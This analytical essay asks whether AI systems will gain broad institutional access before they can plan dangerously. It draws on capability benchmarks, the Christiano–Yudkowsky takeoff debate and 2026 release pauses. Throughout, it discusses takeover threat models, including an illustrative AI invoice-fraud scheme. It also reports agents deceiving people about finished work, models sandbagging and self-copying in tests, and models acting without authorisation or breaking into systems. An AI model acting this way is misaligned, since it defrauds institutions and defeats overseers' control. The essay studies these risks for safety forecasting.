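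The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the claim that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that claim, he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). Public time horizons may therefore lag behind those of a developer's internal models. In late November Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling time.

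METR's other recent work also concentrates on AI research. In September, it evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research (METR, 2026). Over ten working days, it tested the model on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Automated research could make every other ability arrive sooner, but a model can excel at it without being able to predict how someone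 such as a treasury clerk will act.

Even within research, agents succeed much less often on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them.

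The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that METR's horizons, and forecasts based on them, greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He seems right about the length of the horizons. A rough line through OpenAI's four figures puts the 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, while METR's lower bound for an Anthropic model in March was 16 hours. His claim about how fast the horizons are growing is less secure, because the same line implies a doubling about every five months, not far from METR's trend. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success from June to October, but a few months of data from one company can't settle which reading will hold.

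### Attacks, concealment and what the tests leave out

Cybersecurity tests come closest to a contest against someone else. AISI, the British institute that counted the finance connectors, has a simulated network attack with 32 steps. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time and could never retry would finish all 32 in about one attempt in five, and even at 99% it would fail more than a quarter of the time. Real agents can retry, so the exercise tests whether they can recover from surprises as well as complete a long sequence. It tests whether they can predict people's reactions only to the extent that someone in the simulation is defending the network and can respond.

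On shorter cyber tasks, AISI found that the length of task models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that this length took at most about eight months to double. The results cover only models up to October 2025, so they understate what current systems can do.

AISI has also tested abilities a system would need to escape control. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also *sandbag* (deliberately do badly in a test) when a researcher told them to. AISI had not seen any model spontaneously try to copy itself or sandbag. METR's later risk assessment of the AI companies found agents deceiving people into thinking they had finished a hard task, but an agent can hide a shortcut for an afternoon much more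 easily than it can hide an aim for a year.

The table matches the parts of strategic planning with the closest of these tests.

| Part of planning | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a long series of steps in order | METR's time horizon | Most work outside software; reliable values above 16 hours |
| Recovering from surprises | METR's longer debugging tasks; AISI's 32-step attack | Surprises that come from colleagues or customers |
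| Predicting how people will react | METR's open-ended challenges, in part | Suppliers, managers and officials over weeks or months |
| Knowing its own situation | METR's record of cheating, indirectly | Whether the system knows who watches it at work |
| Judging what it does not know | None | Facts that matter to a plan but appear in no instructions |
| Keeping an aim out of view | AISI's sandbagging tests | An aim of the system's own, hidden over a long period |

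The ability to judge what one does not know is the least tested, even though the claim about ignorant early plans depends on it. Researchers could in principle test it by building a mock company with an unwritten check, giving an agent a task that the check would block, and recording whether the agent asks questions, waits or goes ahead. The ability to hide an aim for a long time is harder to test, because the exercise would have to run for months and researchers could not easily distinguish a system that successfully hid an aim from one that never had it.

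### A rough comparison of dates

The dates below are extrapolated from published figures and depend on each trend continuing. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. METR's January figure for models released since 2023 was a doubling every 131 days, a little over four months, while its 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019. The faster rate seems the better guide to the next year or so. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

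For access, the comparison extends results from two of the adoption surveys in a straight line until each reaches 50%. The McKinsey figure is the share of respondents at large organisations who say their employer is scaling agents, and the Census Bureau figure is the share of US businesses that use AI.

| Measure | Starting point | Assumed pace | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month on METR's tasks | At least 16 hours, March 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Spring 2027 |
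| A working month on METR's tasks | At least 16 hours, March 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Early 2028 |
| A working month on OpenAI's research tasks | About 2 hours, October 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Mid-2029 |
| Half of large organisations scaling agents | 40%, May–June 2026 | 13 points a year | Spring 2027 |
| Half of US businesses using AI | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 0.7 points a month | Late 2029 |

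If the length of the METR tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, they will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month at about the same time as agents become widespread in large organisations, and more than two years before half of US businesses use AI at all. If it doubles every seven months, agents will become widespread in large organisations nearly a year before AI systems can complete month-long tasks. If planning is measured with OpenAI's research tasks instead, widespread use of agents in large organisations will come first by about two years.

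Small changes in the inputs move these dates considerably. Sampling error of about four percentage points in McKinsey's 40% could shift the date for large organisations by three or four months either way. If the Census line used data only up to late July 2026, leaving out the rise over the next ten weeks, it would not reach half of businesses until around the start of 2031. Sixteen hours is a lower bound, and if the true value in March was 32 hours, every date calculated from it would come one doubling time earlier. If Anthropic's doubled pace halved the four-month doubling time, the working-month mark would already have been reached in autumn 2026, though nobody has shown that index scores convert into hours so directly. In March 2025, METR projected that this mark would be reached between late 2028 and early 2031.

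Both kinds of line are imperfect measures of broad access and dangerous planning. Half of all large organisations could be scaling up their use of agents while most central banks and defence ministries allow none. For planning, a working month is a round number rather than the point at which harm begins. It describes software work with complete instructions and no opposition. The invoice fraud needs perhaps a day of work, but also some understanding of the people in the treasury office.

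The two lines also show access and planning separately, although each can partly substitute for the other. A weak system that had read the treasury office's messages for a year would not need to foresee the clerk's phone call, which a much stronger system with a horizon of several months might still fail to predict.

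## The case that access comes first

Extrapolated dates can't settle whether broad access or dangerous planning comes first, but an older argument supports access. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the world economy before anyone built an AI far more capable than people. If he is right, many institutions may already be using weaker systems when someone builds the first AI that can plan dangerously.

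Christiano was writing about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from being one useful technology among others to far exceeding human ability. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas Christiano put current growth at 3% to 4% in a later debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The word "slow" is therefore misleading. In a slow takeoff, AI has large effects earlier, relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems, than it does in a fast one.

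### From growth to access

Christiano's argument is about output, so it has to be extended before it applies to institutional access, such as who can read a treasury office's mail. The extended argument has four premises.

| Premise | Is it Christiano's? |
|---|---|
| Somewhat weaker AI systems exist before stronger ones. | Yes |
| The weaker systems are useful enough for organisations to install them widely. | Partly. He claims a large effect on the world, which could come from a few users. |
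| Installing them takes less time than AI needs to go from useful to dangerous. | Partly. He claims that installation gets faster as AI improves. |
| The stronger system inherits the weaker one's access. | No |

If all four hold, AI systems already have broad access when one first becomes able to plan dangerously, and that system gets the same access the day it replaces its predecessor.

Christiano argues that weaker systems come first because investors have a strong incentive to build them. Anyone who could raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world could probably have raised half of it six months earlier. That would have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and it would have earned enormous profits in those six months.

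The premise that AI will be widely installed departs further from Christiano's argument. He claimed that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would affect growth and military power almost as much. In the debate, he pointed out that such an effect need not involve many people. Google was already about 1% of the US economy, he said, and in his scenario it and its peers would make up more like 10% to 20%. An AI that ran chip factories for five companies could raise world output without any exposure to how banks approve payments. Christiano also expected much wider adoption than his opponent did, but that is a separate forecast.

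AI systems can also gain access to institutions with hardly any economic growth. An assistant that summarises a ministry's mail badly adds almost nothing to economic output, but it still has access to the mail. So someone could reject Christiano's forecast about the economy and still expect broad access to come first, without contradiction.

He thought that current AI is slow to deploy, that powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and that systems in between will take an intermediate time. The access argument also needs a comparison between how long organisations take to install weaker systems and how long remains before stronger ones exist, which his view doesn't provide. Faster installation doesn't clearly support the argument either. If a powerful AI can be running in a thousand offices within a month, its deployment depends much less on weaker systems having been installed first.

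### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, commented on the essay almost section by section in September 2021. He and Christiano then debated it in an online chat. Most of Yudkowsky's objections have similar versions that apply to the argument about access.

He argued that a system can have nearly all of a technology's ingredients without having nearly all of its effects. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that contained 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. If AI is like this, models missing only the last few ingredients may be too weak for any bank to install.

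Christiano had anticipated the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that developers optimise their systems for usefulness at every stage, whereas evolution did not optimise chimpanzees for it. In the debate he predicted that AI's output in any given field would rise gradually until it was comparable to that of people, and that AI's impact would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double. The adoption figures since 2021 partly support him, because organisations have bought a great deal of AI that was nowhere near able to run the invoice fraud. But the figures don't show that the final progress towards dangerous planning will also be gradual.

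Yudkowsky next objected that institutions are slow for reasons that better technology doesn't remove. He attributed much of the lag in deployment to adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis". He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was for permission to sell it. An AI that could build houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them. Christiano replied by listing things that AI could improve anyway, including factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment. He thought some jurisdictions might refuse to build, but the whole world probably wouldn't.

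Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against access than against growth. A new vaccine needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, but a manufacturer can usually connect an AI assistant to its own mailboxes without official permission. In *heretical thoughts on ai by eli dourado*, a review of an essay on AI and the economy, the reviewer came to think that AI might not transform the economy much until it was capable of taking over the world. Even if that is right, assistants could have been reading companies' email for years by then. In a defence ministry, though, rules govern who may read a document, so the objection applies fully there.

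He also expected prototypes to be far ahead of products. The first dangerous system might be an odd research project outside the industry's main areas of investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were. No system already in use would closely resemble it. Christiano thought that individual projects make sudden leaps all the time but that the leading ones rarely do, because the people working on them have already taken the easy gains. He said that earlier systems could have done practically the same things as the dangerous prototype. If the prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier would have been able to do so in a month.

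Christiano did think an abrupt takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Something similar could happen with access to institutions. If a group of central banks kept AI out for ten years and then admitted it all at once, the first model they used might already plan very well. Access would then have come second at those banks, even if AI had progressed gradually.

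Yudkowsky's argument against expecting gradual warnings also lends some support to the case that access comes first. He argued that a small difference in an AI's ability to hide can produce a large difference in its behaviour. An AI that could conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want to be caught, while one confident of complete concealment would strike. But a system that behaves well because it expects to be caught otherwise looks trustworthy to its operators. Yudkowsky predicted that operators would be pleased with an AI that avoided what they considered bad, and pleased operators tend to grant more permissions.

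Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. Christiano said the main thing he learned was that Yudkowsky did not expect a very profitable model to come from nowhere, because of regulation and general sluggishness, even if a world-ending one could. That makes the disagreement hard to test in advance. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their exchanges, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so his position is less firm than the debate may suggest.

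The idea that a new AI system could inherit the access of an earlier one comes up only once in the debate, in an exchange about cars. Yudkowsky imagined that the company whose AI ended the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, which would normally have been approved a few years later. Christiano answered that self-driving cars would very likely be on the roads by then, so the relevant question was whether the improvements could be deployed to those cars. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to their different timelines. Christiano's answer assumes that a better system can simply be installed where an earlier one is already in use, and the access argument depends on the same being true in institutions.

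### How a new model keeps old permissions

At the manufacturer, the invoice application has its own account in the mail and payment systems, much as an employee would. The model runs inside a scaffold, which companies also call a *harness*. When an invoice arrives, the harness uses the account to fetch the related messages and sends them to the model. The model replies with text, perhaps a request to open the supplier's record, and the harness uses the account to open it. The mail server checks the account but has no information about which model the harness is using.

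The model's name is a setting in the harness. If an engineer replaces it with the name of a newer model, the next invoice goes to that model, with the same messages and tools. The newer model gets access to the treasury office's mail without anyone deciding to grant it, and keeps that access unless someone decides to remove it.

Many companies have deliberately made it easier to switch models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes gateways, which sit between a company's applications and its AI suppliers and let engineers change models with a single line of code. Some gateways include a router, which chooses a model for each request. Varun Talwar, co-founder of Tetrate, which sells such software, said that some customers no longer care which model they get. With a router, several models may share one application's access on the same afternoon, with no handover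 at which anyone could review that access. Talwar also said that Tetrate was not yet "fully there" in matching models to tasks, and that customers try automatic selection with one team before relying on it.

Replacing the model is harder inside an application that customers or employees already depend on. In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the surrounding application. Marshall reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who said over a month. Another 13% said it took almost no effort. Of everyone surveyed, about a third reported a swap that took a few weeks or more, and 6% reported one that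 was nearly effortless.

Replacing a model takes work because engineers write prompts, tools and tests for the model they started with, and a new model may behave differently with all of them. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, said executives often wrongly assume that a newer model will give better results. Among respondents whose companies had swapped a model, 55% said the new one performed at least as well as the old. The other 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

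A few weeks' delay in adopting new models does little to weaken the argument. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in one month and 68% in three. A company that takes a month to replace each model is therefore running one slightly behind the best available, with all the permissions in place. Going back to the old model keeps the new one from inheriting that access for a while, but the account and the mail archive will still be there the next time the company upgrades.

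What a model has learned through *fine-tuning*, meaning further training on a company's own examples, does not carry over so easily. Ren Zhang, who heads AI products at PayPal, told VentureBeat that a new model has to be fine-tuned again, and that PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning partly for this reason. If the old invoice model had learned the clerk's habit from training examples, the company would still have the messages after replacing the model, but it would have to repeat the training to keep what the model had learned from those examples. A company that relies less on fine-tuning and more on letting its model look things up also makes the old model's knowledge easier for the next one to acquire.

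The survey is weaker evidence for inheritance than the 47% figure makes it seem. The questions Marshall reports are about effort and performance, not permissions. Engineers who spend five weeks on an application may cut back what it can access, or they may leave its account alone because it is the one part that still works. VentureBeat didn't ask why companies swapped models or whether the new ones were cheaper, so some replacements may have been worse planners than the old models. PayPal, for instance, tried a smaller and faster model for its shopping agent in internal testing. The respondents' production systems presumably ranged from trivial to sensitive, and what holds for a help-desk chatbot may not hold for a bank's payment system, where a security office might require fresh approval for every model.

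Where a new model does inherit its predecessor's access, the slowness of institutions matters less. Suppose a ministry takes two years to approve its first assistant. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that time (about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months), so an assistant chosen for its one-hour horizon is badly out of date by the time the ministry can use it. But if the approval covers the application and not the particular model, the ministry can switch to the current model within a month or two, and it goes through the long wait only once. The access argument therefore requires only that each institution has installed some model before dangerous planners exist, even if that model is weak and out of date.

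### Rival suppliers and downloadable models

The owner of an installed application can switch it only to a model they can get. A developer might train a model that can plan dangerously and withhold it, so that it never inherits the permissions customers gave to older systems. Competition limits how long this protects anyone. If three other developers sell something similar a few months later, the permissions pass to a rival's model instead.

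In the debate, Christiano argued that once companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars, competition makes it hard for any of them to pull ahead, though it could still happen. Yudkowsky cited TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, as a company with an advantage its rivals lacked despite investing billions. They were closer on what would happen if one developer held back. Yudkowsky expected that if the people running a worrying AI backed off, somebody else would go ahead.

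*Open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make restraint by a single company even less effective. If they trail the best closed models by about four months, and capability doubles in about the same time, they are one doubling behind. When a developer withholds a model that can complete 64-hour tasks, a ministry could already download one that can complete 32-hour tasks, and four months later it could download one as capable as the withheld model. If the swap took another month, a comparable model would inherit access about five months after the first dangerous planner appeared. If the lag were a year, open-weight models would be three doublings behind, and the downloadable model would manage only eight-hour tasks when the closed one reached 64 hours.

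Downloadable models may also reach places that closed ones do not. An organisation can run one on its own computers without sending confidential documents to an outside company, which removes a common reason for refusing access. The supplier can't withdraw the model afterwards or watch for misuse.

The argument from competition is incomplete. A four-month lag on benchmarks may be longer on the parts of planning that benchmarks miss, and the rival that catches up might be aligned even though the withheld model was not. Competition makes it likely that *some* strong planner inherits the access, but the claim about well-informed plans also requires that planner to be misaligned.

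### Software development

Programming is the field where access most clearly came before strong planning. During the 2021 debate, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex was new, and Christiano thought it wasn't useful yet. He predicted "crappy coding assistants" that would improve gradually until they sped up programming very significantly. Events have followed that path fairly closely. An assistant needs to see the surrounding code to suggest the next line, so programmers gave their tools access to it when the best models could complete tasks of only about half a minute. By the time agents could work for hours, programmers had been giving AI access to their repositories for several years.

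Each of the four premises is easy to defend for coding assistants. Even a weak assistant saves some typing. A programmer can often install one in an afternoon, and changing the model may only require picking another name from a menu. Mistakes are comparatively easy to catch and undo, because tests find many of them within minutes and the repository keeps earlier versions. Regulation was never much of an obstacle either. Yudkowsky expected it to hold AI back almost everywhere else, but he named Codex as an example from a relatively unregulated industry, the kind in which he would bet on a sudden jump in income.

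A treasury office offers almost none of these conditions. Nobody can undo a payment by restoring an earlier version. No automatic test shows that a summary of the minister's mail left out an important objection. The official who reads the summary probably can't install software on her own computer. Checking a weak assistant's work may therefore take such an office more time than the assistant saves, which would delay the first installation until models were much better.

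A coding agent also learns little from its access about people such as the clerk, and that access does not spread the way planning skill does. If training on software makes a model better at carrying out long plans, at least some of the improvement is available wherever the model is run. Permission to read a million repositories does not let the model read a finance ministry's email, because the ministry has to grant that access itself. A ministry that waits until 2029 to connect its first assistant will be connecting a model with the planning skill that models have by then.

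## The case that planning capability comes first

AI that can plan dangerously will probably exist long before it has broad access to institutions if Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right about how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two Princeton computer scientists argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, however fast the models improve. Broad access could take even longer if developers keep their strongest models from customers, or if organisations take back access they have already given to AI agents.

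### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision by a person or organisation to use a product. *Diffusion* is the broader spread of adoption, which can require companies to reorganise and governments to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in models does not produce an equally sudden change in what hospitals or tax offices do.

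Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with a motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt add that such a technology can reduce output at first, because firms pay for the restructuring before they benefit from it.

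AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most relied on simple regression models, which statisticians have used for decades. A major reason, they argue, is that errors in more complex models are hard to find before the models are in use. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found.

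The lag in safety-critical uses shows how slowly institutions let software make decisions, but an AI system could learn how an institution works without making any. A bank may be decades behind in letting a complex model decide who gets a loan, yet be among the first to let one summarise its mail. US financial firms already use AI more than the average firm does. So the lag is stronger evidence that institutions will be slow to let AI act than that they will be slow to let it read their documents.

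Slow reorganisation does limit what an AI system can read in another way, though. A firm that has only added an assistant to its old procedures still does much of its work outside the systems the assistant can read. At the manufacturer in the invoice example, the clerk would go on looking up numbers in her own address book and telephoning suppliers. The company would have to write her check down, or replace it with one that software could carry out, only if it rebuilt its payment process around AI. On this view, an AI system may have read all of a company's mail and still have little information about how the company works, because the company has not yet changed enough to put that information in its files.

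### Whether power has to be granted

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, also expects AI's capabilities to advance ahead of its effect on the economy, but he finds this alarming. He argues that a *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could well come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster, by which he means something like 9% a year or more. He accepts that it could also come years afterwards.

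He compares two delays. Some AI abilities would speed up economic growth, but only after companies had deployed them widely. Other abilities would allow an AI to take control, also after some delay. The two sets of abilities may not arrive together, and the two delays may differ in length. In one of his scenarios, new technology takes several years to spread far enough to affect world output, whereas a secretly misaligned AI needs much less time because it only has to neutralise its opposition.

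Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still following roughly the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It challenges Christiano's forecast of early economic growth, but Christiano told him that he was not convinced. Christiano expects companies to develop AI products quickly enough to deploy each one in the months or years before a substantially better one exists.

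The colonial example shows that power can come before growth. It is much weaker evidence that power can come before access, because by 1700 Europeans had ports and harbour forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia and had had plenty of time to learn how the kingdoms inland worked. Slow growth also doesn't mean that AI has little access, since AI could be used everywhere without being very productive. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports the planning-first view only if growth is slow because few organisations have deployed AI.

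Kokotajlo disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether an AI can get power in any way except through deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that long before an organisation let a system make consequential decisions, the system would have to prove reliable in less important ones. On their view, an AI that can plan brilliantly but has not gone through this process lacks the access it would need to do much harm, and slow diffusion gives people time to find its faults. If Kokotajlo is right that an AI could take power without anyone granting it, slow diffusion increases the danger, because the dangerous system arrives when most institutions have had little practice with weaker ones and have built few defences.

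The invoice fraud illustrates both positions. An agent inside the manufacturer's payment software can commit the fraud only because the company installed it there. A model running on its developer's computers has no such access, but it might steal an employee's password or pay somebody to register the fictitious supplier. In 2026 several models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, so it is no longer plausible that AI gets access only when an organisation grants it.

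A weaker form of the premise is easier to defend, which is that an AI system may need to be deployed in an institution to understand it, even if it can break in without being deployed. A stolen password opens whatever its owner can open, but only until somebody notices, and an intruder who searches widely is more likely to be noticed. An agent with permission to read the treasury office's mail can do so every day for a year without raising suspicion. This would support Narayanan and Kapoor's position on plans that need detailed knowledge of people, but Kokotajlo's worry about cruder plans would largely remain.

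### Restricted, delayed and shelved releases in 2026

Organisations cannot adopt a model until its developer releases it. In 2026, the developers of several of the strongest models, and in one case the US government, restricted or postponed releases.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned article hostile to the company, gives this account and adds that members of a Discord chat group gained access to the model on the first day. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months.

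On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public but not Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, because it judged the cyber risk too great. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. After Fable's release, the government restricted it. The newsletter points out that if people could easily get round Fable's safeguards, its release might create national security risks large enough to justify intervention. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173*, seven days into what he called a pause in deployment, that the chance of it ending by 1 July was a little under one half.

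Over the summer, developers began to restrict training as well as release. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models acted without authorisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users in early September (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). OpenAI was reported on 28 September to have halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists that decision among the year's incidents.

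Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, suggested in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies consistently withheld them, planning ability would keep growing inside a few laboratories while other institutions used older models.

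By November some people in the industry thought this was already happening. On the 24th the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. People at the companies and in the wider research community were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some sources thought the control problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

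The report is the most direct evidence that a large gap has opened between the models that exist and the ones customers can use. But Mills names none of the sources and gives no figure for "far more powerful." Employees who think their employer is moving too fast may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic that it might hold back even when doing so was costly. In the replies Mills reports, neither company said how far ahead its internal models are.

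Mills also cites public results from unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. These suggest that the gap is real, at least in mathematics. A proof requires a very long chain of reasoning, but no one is working against the prover, so such results are weak evidence of whether the same models could predict what a suspicious clerk will do.

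### What Anthropic has paused

Amodei announced further delays on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described three separate measures, which some news reports conflated. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six-week delay to the model's public release, but Amodei gave that figure for training.

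The six-week delay applies to *pretraining*, the long initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January (the paragraph is reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main reasons were to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. Smaller-scale research and development continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

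In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei says Anthropic recently paused "the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. The pause delayed some launches and has no end date. As worded, it does not cover models already on sale, and "general release" seems to leave room for giving a new model to selected customers.

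As a third measure, Anthropic delayed the full deployment of one frontier model to its own staff, and limited the model's use while testing continued and the company strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described this in the past tense and did not name the model in that passage. The essay also introduces a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help develop its successors.

The pretraining delay and the release pause affect the order of planning and access in opposite ways. If Anthropic trains its next model six weeks later, strong planning also arrives later, while customers keep connecting existing models to their mail and payment systems, so access is more likely to come first. A release pause makes planning more likely to come first, because planning can improve inside the company while customers wait. Predicting how a developer's slowdown will affect the order therefore requires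 knowing whether training or release has slowed.

It is also unclear how much the pretraining delay changes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Freedom Bunker notes that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October. Neither point shows that the delay makes no difference. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This is more than the company would have needed to do for publicity alone.

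### When better AI leads a firm to deploy less

Access can also shrink after an organisation has granted it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that US banks were restricting their own AI agents. Broad access would have to include sensitive institutions such as banks, so this is some evidence against the assumption that access only grows. But a bank that only stops its agents from sending payments still lets them learn from its mail.

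A firm may have good reason to use AI less as the AI improves. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows this with a mathematical model in which a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend protecting it from attackers, taking everything else as given.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How widely the firm deploys AI (the firm chooses this) |
| d | What it spends on security (the firm chooses this) |
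| θ | How capable the AI is |
| λ | How severe a breach would be, given the firm's existing controls |
| μ | How ready the firm is to benefit from AI, for example because its processes are standardised |
| a(θ) | *Authority exposure*: the data access, reach and power to act that come with a system of capability θ |

Choi's basic version assumes that authority exposure rises in step with capability, so that a(θ) = θ. The firm's profit from AI is then

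profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the firm's earnings from AI, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which rises ever faster as deployment spreads. The fraction α / (α + d) is the chance that an attacker gets in through the firm's AI systems, which rises with wider deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a successful attack is λαθ, and the last term is security spending.

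For any level of deployment, the firm should go on spending on security until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. When λθ is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Above that, the best amount is d = α(√(λθ) − 1), which brings the chance of a breach down to 1/√(λθ). Putting this back into the profit formula gives the best level of deployment:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

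Each unit of capability θ now adds one unit to the best level of deployment through higher earnings, but it also increases what the firm loses to attacks and to defending against them. That loss grows with the square root of θ, so it rises steeply at first and then flattens. If λ is greater than 1, the loss grows faster than earnings until θ reaches λ, and over that range a more capable AI makes the firm deploy less. Above λ, earnings grow faster and deployment recovers. If λ is 1 or less, better AI never reduces deployment. Choi also assumes that λ is less than μ + 1, since otherwise the firm could use no AI at all at some levels of capability.

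The next table puts invented values into Choi's formula, with λ = 4 and μ = 5. Its last column multiplies deployment by authority exposure to give a rough measure of the total authority the firm's AI systems hold.

| Capability (θ) | Best deployment without cyber risk | Best deployment with cyber risk | Total authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| 16 | 21 | 6 | 96 |

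When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm cuts deployment by a third. Yet the total authority of its AI systems more than doubles, because each remaining system has four times as much as before. At least with these values, deploying less AI concentrates AI's access in fewer places but does not reduce it in the sense that matters here.

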